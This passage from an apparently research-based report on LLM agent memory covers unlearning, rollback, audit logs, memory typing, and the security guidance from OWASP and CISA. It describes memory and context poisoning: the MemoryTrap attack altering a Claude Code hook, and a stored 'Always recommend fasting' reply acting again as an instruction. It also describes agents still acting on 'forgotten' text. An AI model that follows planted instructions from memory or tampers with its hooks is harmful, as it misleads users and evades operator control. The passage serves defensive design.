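To apply the filter, the shop has to keep its list of deletions out of the rollback, as with the audit history, or going back to June 1 would erase the entry about Ben. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a permanent blocklist of identifiers for deleted memories, which the program checks at retrieval. This check stops the agent from using a restored ticket but leaves the text in storage, so the program should apply the list before it puts the restored copy into use.

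### Repairing only the affected part

Restoring everything to remove one false rule is wasteful if the shop knows what the rule affected. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective repair. A program builds a graph that connects memories to the agent's later conclusions and actions, then traces everything downstream of the faulty memory. It checks which of those items have trustworthy support from elsewhere. It then plans which memories to delete or quarantine, and which steps to discard, keep or run again. It reruns only the affected steps that matter to the answer.

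If the false rule led the shop's agent to record that a refund was approved, the repair would discard that conclusion but keep the order number, which the sales records confirm independently. Lin and colleagues report that the method improves immediate recovery and lowers its cost, although some faults recur.

Independent support is a good reason to keep an item after an error, but it may not be after a privacy request. If Ben wants the shop to forget his hospital stay, the shop should also delete any second record that confirms it. The design in *Agentic Unlearning* counts references to each item so that it can preserve those that other memories share. The shop's digest draws on Ben's ticket and perhaps forty others, so keeping it would be acceptable only if the program rewrote it without Ben's ticket.

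A task that is still running needs a different repair, because deleting a stored record doesn't change what the agent has already read. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, found that deleting the record of a secret left the secret as easy to recover as doing nothing, with leak rates of 86% to 100%. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work when they asked one ordinary question, but a set of six differently designed questions recovered the secret every time. In another test, they removed a withdrawn preference from the source text. The agent never wrote the forbidden words again, but it still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes because its own summary had paraphrased it.

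Their remedy is to replay the task without the unwanted text. The program finds the step τ at which the text first entered, restores the agent's state from just before it, and runs the remaining steps on the cleaned inputs. If the task has T steps so far, the number to rerun is

T − τ + 1

If Ben's ward entered at step 81 of 90, the program would rerun 10 steps instead of all 90. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method in their model can always rerun fewer steps. In their tests, the replayed agent behaved like one that had started from scratch, but recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens.

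The proof assumes that the model gives the same output for the same input, and that the remaining inputs would have been the same if the text had never appeared. A conversation may not satisfy the second assumption. If the agent asked Ben whether to deliver to the ward and he answered "yes, there", his answer would stay in the cleaned history even though the replayed agent might never ask the question. The proof also assumes that the agent hasn't committed any action outside its own system since step τ.

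### Actions that have already happened

Restoring a memory or a checkpoint can't reverse a refund or unsend an email, and another company's agent may have stored what the email said. Su and colleagues explicitly exclude effects on outside services from their rollback.

Replay can make matters worse if it repeats an action. If a program reruns ten steps and one of them pays Ben £30, it could pay him twice. Yao and colleagues therefore simulate consequential tools during replay and remove duplicate actions. The shop could prevent duplicate refunds by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment function reject any number it has already used.

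If an action is already complete, the shop has to compensate for it with a new one, such as asking for the money back or sending a correction. To do this, it has to know which memory led to which action. Ding and colleagues therefore treat outside commitments as part of an agent's record and require links back to the internal state that authorised them. The shop can use these links to find every refund that followed from the false rule, including those in tasks that ended weeks ago.

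Plans the agent hasn't carried out yet are more urgent, because the shop can still stop them. If Ben's request arrives on Wednesday, the shop should cancel or reassign Thursday's visit to the ward before looking for old digests. Otherwise the agent could send the courier his ward details again while the deletion is under way.

### An audit log that must also forget

The shop needs a lasting log to trace wrongful refunds and prove that it handled Ben's request properly. But if the log included a copy of his ticket, keeping the log forever would defeat the deletion. The retention rules for case histories also apply to logs. Designers have proposed several ways to keep the log useful without storing what the customer wrote.

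One is to keep the links and discard the content, like the log of ticket numbers suggested for case histories. An auditor can then trace a refund to a ticket, but can't check whether the ticket justified it. The links can also reveal information, because LinEra leaves them unencrypted so that the program can compute keys from them. Anyone with the files can see an item's size, when the program created it and how many others came from it. If a surviving entry is called "deliveries to cancer ward", its link to Ben's ticket may disclose more than the ticket's number does.

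Another approach is to keep a fingerprint of the deleted text so that the program can recognise the text if it comes back. An ordinary hash is a poor choice for short secrets. A five-digit door code has only 100,000 possible values, so an attacker could hash them all almost instantly and compare the results. Saleh and colleagues used a fingerprint that also depends on a secret key, which prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Their filter blocked every attempt to write the exact secret back into memory, but it did not remove copies that were already there. It also detects only exact matches, so a fingerprint of "Ben is in hospital" would not catch "Ben's in hospital".

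Encryption allows the shop to keep a complete log and make selected entries unreadable later by destroying their keys. This is the most useful of the three methods for backups and append-only logs, which the shop can't easily edit. Ameur and colleagues argue that an operator could use it to show that no key exists anywhere to decrypt the deleted message or its derivatives. As with the other methods, an investigator who later needs the ticket's contents can't recover them. To suspend a deletion while it investigates an attack, the shop has to act before it destroys the key.

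The method also depends on encrypting every copy from the start. A plain-text history file like Mem0's would keep the ticket readable whatever happened to the keys. LinEra's guarantee also assumes that the attacker never obtained the pre-deletion keys. If the shop backed up its key store every night, anyone who restored last week's keys and encrypted tickets could read Ben's ticket again. The shop therefore has to keep old keys out of its ordinary backups and make sure that rolling back the memory never rolls back the keys.

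## Whether the boundaries between types can be enforced

The controls for each type of memory work only if software can tell the types apart. The invented shop can't restrict policy changes to the returns manager, or review every skill before use, unless its program can identify which items are policy and which are skills. The cognitive architecture Soar kept its procedural, semantic and episodic memories apart by design, but Ding and colleagues point out that in a language-model agent, a case, a fact and a skill are often the same kind of text entry, distinguished only by a tag.

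### One sentence in three roles

Suppose Ana's kettle leaks and soaks its box. On May 4 an employee makes an exception for her and writes, "Kettles can come back without the box." What this sentence does later depends on where the program puts it:

| Where the sentence is | Role | What happens when Ben returns a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ticket, with the date and the employee's name | Record | Nothing changes for Ben |
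| The store of facts | Fact | The agent tells Ben he can throw his box away |
| The standing instructions | Instruction | The agent accepts Ben's kettle without asking about the box |

The record is true, but the other two entries turn one exception into a policy. The sentence doesn't mention Ana or the leak, so its wording doesn't show which role is right.

A tag helps only if it is correct and some part of the software acts on it. If the same model writes the entry and chooses the tag, and it mistakes the exception for policy, it will tag it as policy. Once the program copies the entry into the context window, the tag is only more text in the same string. The model may still follow the ticket as an example even if it is tagged "record", because agents tend to copy past cases.

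### What separate stores can and can't do

Ding and colleagues explain that Soar's boundaries took almost no extra work because it was a closed, hand-built system. A procedural rule could not silently corrupt an episodic record. CoALA, the framework that brought the four types to language agents, kept the names of the stores, but it doesn't specify which store may authorise an action or how to undo the effects of a corrupted store.

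Soar's boundaries controlled how an item entered a store, but they didn't ensure it was true. An agent could deliberately store a fact that was false, reason from it, and end up with a new rule based on it. Similar boundaries in the shop would keep the sentence about boxes out of the policy until someone deliberately added it, but they wouldn't stop a manager who had misread Ana's ticket from adding it.

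A developer can rebuild part of this separation with ordinary permissions, for example by letting the agent write tickets but not policy. But text from every store ends up in the same context window, where the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions. Software can enforce a boundary when the agent writes to a store or calls a tool, but not while the model is reading.

### Other ways to divide memory

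The four types are also only one way to classify what an agent stores. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, because papers on "agent memory" described very different things and their many overlapping terms had made the subject harder to follow. It classifies memories by what form they take, what function they serve, and how they change over time.

The forms are text-like units, the model's weights, and latent memory (the model's internal states). The functions are factual, experiential and working memory. The shop's returns policy would be factual, while a past ticket used as an example and a skill learned from such tickets would both be experiential. That grouping makes sense for studying how agents improve, but it is less useful for security, because the agent reads a ticket but may run a skill.

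Knowing a memory's form is more useful for control than knowing its type. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds that memory stored outside the model has the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, while memory in caches and weights has the weakest support for audit and deletion. A refund script and a procedure learned in the weights are both procedural memory, so classifying them by type alone would hide this difference.

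Hu and colleagues also describe memory as a single container. They say short-term and long-term memory differ in when the program writes and reads them, and don't need separate modules. This accurately describes many systems, but the design isn't necessarily safe. Han and colleagues use the psychological types only as vocabulary, yet they attribute many failures to merging different types into one store or summary.

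Roynard divides memory by how each item should change:

| Layer | What it holds | How it changes | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What is true | A newer claim supersedes an older one | All agents |
| Memory | What happened | It fades unless something reinforces it | One agent |
| Wisdom | What works | Someone or something revises it when enough evidence accumulates | Drawn from several sources |
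| Intelligence | The capacity to reason | Nothing remains after the model call | One call |

Roynard's hardest case comes from machine learning. Gradient clipping limits the size of a model's training updates, and an agent might learn that a limit above 1.0 destabilises the training of a certain image model. This finding belongs in Knowledge, but it also implies a directive to keep the limit at 1.0 or below, which belongs in Wisdom. He stores both, so that new evidence can supersede the finding and changed circumstances can lead to a revised directive.

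If the shop stores both a finding and a directive based on it, the two can come to disagree. Suppose it stores the finding that its kettles leak at the lid seal and the directive "check the lid seal first". The manufacturer later fixes the seal, and the shop updates the finding. The agent will keep asking customers about their seals unless the program has linked the two entries and flags the directive for review.

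Roynard concedes that a single layer could hold both kinds of entry, with one field for how stable each is and another for its source. He objects that a single update mechanism would then have to handle both supersession and revision based on evidence. That is a reason for two update rules but not necessarily for two stores, since a program can choose the rule by reading a field. He has implemented his design in two programming languages, which shows that it is feasible but not that it works better than one store.

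Even careful researchers can disagree about how to classify a simple entry. Roynard classes "user prefers dark mode" as Knowledge because it is a checkable fact. Ding and colleagues treat preferences separately from facts, because an agent reasons about a fact but applies a preference as a standing instruction. Two well-designed programs could therefore tag the same sentence differently and protect it differently.

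### Six properties of each item

Ding and colleagues suggest describing each item by its properties as well as by its type. They write a stored item as

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content and τ is a timestamp. The other letters stand for authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. The table applies these six to two facts from the shop, both of which count as semantic memory:

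| Property | Question | "Ana prefers email" | The courier's bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (a) | Who or what allows it to influence an action? | Ana | The accounts manager |
| Scope (c) | Who may use it, and for what? | The agent, in Ana's chats | The program that pays the courier |
| Mutability (m) | How may it change? | Ana can change it at any time | It stays locked until the accounts manager approves a change |
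| Provenance (p) | Where did it come from? | A message from Ana | A signed contract |
| Recoverability (r) | Can the shop undo what the agent did because of it? | Mostly, with an apology | Perhaps not, once the money has gone |
| Actionability (k) | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | Preference | Evidence that a payment script reads |

A single rule for semantic memory would suit only one of these entries. If the rule required a manager's approval, Ana would have to wait before she could ask for a phone call instead. If it let anyone in a chat change an entry, a stranger could redirect the courier's payments.

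The properties also affect each other. Provenance provides evidence of authority, and an item that can trigger an action needs stronger authority and a better way to undo the result. Yet most memory systems explicitly represent only an item's content. Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with mutability and only 72 with authority.

The practical objection is that someone has to fill in the fields. An agent that saves 500 memories a week would need 3,000 property values a week, and if the model supplied them, an attacker who could influence its tags could influence the values too. Type gives a workable default, because a developer can decide once that new tickets are private to the customer and that new skills need a review.

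Ding and colleagues also keep types. They define a type as a group of items with the same actionability and a characteristic pattern of other properties. Their values for actionability include "preference", "policy" and "skill", which are nearly types themselves. They also consider the objection that most agent memories are disposable, so detailed controls would take more effort than they justify. They answer that an item needs these controls if the agent both keeps it and can do something consequential with it. For the shop, that includes the courier's bank details but probably not a note that Ana likes short replies.

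The two approaches work well together if type sets the starting rules and the properties can make them stricter. Ordinary code can set several properties without using the model. It can take the source from the channel a message came through, the scope from the customer's login, and the authority from a list the shop maintains. Actionability is harder to settle in advance, because a fact that the agent only mentions today may feed a payment program next month. The payment program therefore has to check an item's properties when it uses the item, whatever tag the item had when the agent saved it.

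### Where two agents keep their memories

The programming agent Claude Code divides its memory mainly by author. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write files called CLAUDE.md, and the model writes its own notes in a separate "auto memory". This is how the two worked in June 2026:

| | CLAUDE.md files | Auto memory |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Project facts, conventions and standing rules | Build commands, debugging notes and preferences |
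| Location | Separate files for the organisation, the user and the project | MEMORY.md and topic files in one folder per project, on one machine |
| Loading | In full at the start, except files in subfolders, which load when needed | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md at the start, topic files when needed |
| Earlier versions | For shared project files, in the team's version control | No built-in history described |
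| Deletion | By hand | By hand |

Both kinds of file mix facts with instructions, though Anthropic recommends moving multi-step procedures into skills, which load only when relevant. Roynard adds that Claude Code sorts memories into four types (user, feedback, project and reference) but stores them all as the same kind of text, with the same rules for how long they last.

Claude Code enforces a different boundary, between text that the model reads and settings that the program applies. It sends CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that the model may not follow it. If two rules conflict, the model may follow either one. To block a command whatever the model decides, such as one that publishes code directly, a company has to use the program's permission settings or a hook that runs before each tool call. Those settings and hooks need protection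 too, since the MemoryTrap attack altered a hook.

Biotrackr, a small health-data assistant, separates its stores more strictly. Its developer, Velida, explains in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* that the assistant saves conversations in a database with a partition for each session. It fetches health data live and caches the raw results for five minutes to an hour. The system prompt and tool list load from a configuration that the agent can't change, so a conversation can't rewrite the agent's procedures. Soar provided roughly the same protection.

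The separation ends when the user reopens an old conversation. Velida gives the example of an earlier reply that contained the instruction "Always recommend fasting". The database stores it as part of a record, but in the context window it can work as an instruction again. The conversations also have no expiry date, though Velida suggests 90 days. All sessions share one cache, which is acceptable for a side project with a single user but could show one person another's data in a service with many users.

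### A draft data format for memory

In July 2026 two authors proposed a common format that would record both an item's type and its state. Infantado and Leroux (2026), in *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, call each stored item a Memory Object. Every object has a type, such as "observation", "claim", "decision" or "summary", along with a record of its origin and a fixed identity. Any change to its content or official status creates a new version and an entry in an append-only log. Each object also has four separate states:

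| State | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Scratch, candidate, active, superseded, deprecated, archived |
| Validation | Unverified, corroborated, disputed, rejected |
| Availability | Available, partially redacted, redacted, deleted |
| Retention | Retained, expired, pending deletion, legal hold |

The shop could store the employee's message to Ana as an observation. A program could later propose the general claim "Kettles can come back without the box" and save it as a new object, marked as a candidate and unverified. A normal search returns only objects that are active, corroborated, available and retained, so the agent wouldn't see the claim until a reviewer had approved it. A program also can't change the type of an existing version. It has to create a new version or object, with a record of where it came from.

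Deleting an object replaces it with a tombstone, a final version that keeps only the details the shop's policy allows. A legal hold blocks deletion. The draft warns that search indexes and backups can keep sensitive content after someone deletes the original, and it doesn't require immediate removal from backups.

The format has no standard type for a skill or procedure. A developer can define one as an extension, but the draft doesn't specify what checks a skill should pass before an agent runs it. The states are only as reliable as the program that sets them. The program supplies the starting values when it creates an object, so it could save a false claim as active and corroborated unless the shop's policy prevents it. The authors note that "corroborated" doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

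The format is a proposal by two people. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft includes a statement that it is not an IETF standard, and it expires on January 20, 2027. A company that advertises its memory product as following this draft is therefore following a proposal rather than a standard.

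### What security guidance asks for

Most security guidance groups its advice by risk or by who may use a memory, and gives little weight to the four types. In December 2025 the security organisation OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications, developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The sixth, ASI06, is memory and context poisoning.

Velida reports that the entry has nine guidelines. Six of them ask developers to:

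- encrypt stored data and restrict access to it
- scan new memories before saving them
- keep users' sessions and different subject areas apart
- accept only authenticated sources, and keep sensitive data for less time
- record where each memory came from, and watch for suspicious updates
- stop the agent's own output from automatically becoming trusted memory

These six rely on properties such as source, scope and sensitivity, and none has separate rules for cases, facts and skills. The last of the six would help with the sentence about boxes, since it would stop the agent from turning its own summary of Ana's ticket into policy without a check.

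OWASP also offers software for this risk. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a program that sits between an agent and its memory store and screens everything the agent reads or writes. It keeps a hash of entries that should never change and flags any alteration made outside the normal route. A developer could use this to protect the returns policy, but the protection would depend on someone marking the policy as unchangeable, not on its being semantic memory.

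AWS similarly advises customers to check memory for tampering at every read, keep an append-only version history and validate every route into memory, including the consolidation of old memories. These measures would apply equally to tickets and skills.

Government guidance addresses agents more generally. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on agentic AI. TechInformed reports that agentic systems use memory alongside tools, data sources and planning, and that the guidance covers five risk areas: privilege, design and configuration,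 behaviour, structure, and accountability.

A memory problem can fall into several of these areas. The shop's refund script creates a privilege risk if it can read every customer's tickets, and an accountability risk if nobody can tell which ticket led to a refund. A company that organises its controls by memory type would therefore also need to map those controls to these areas when reporting its risks.

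### Evidence for separate rules

Several experiments offer evidence on whether separate rules are worth the effort. Mullick and Tüzün's system performed worse without its separate rates for different kinds of personal fact, but those facts were all semantic memories. Authority labels succeeded in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, which supports controlling items by their properties.

In MPBench, the choice of agent mattered more than the type of memory, so a Hermes user would probably gain more from changing how the program loads its memories than from adding a separate rule for facts.

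None of these experiments compared separate rules for each memory type with one set of rules for everything on the same agent. Such a test would have to count the attacks each arrangement stopped, the useful memories it blocked and the approvals it required. The shop could try a small version on a test copy of its agent by submitting the sentence about boxes as a ticket, a fact and an instruction, once under each arrangement. It could then count how often the agent accepts a kettle without its box and how often it turns down a return that an employee had approved.
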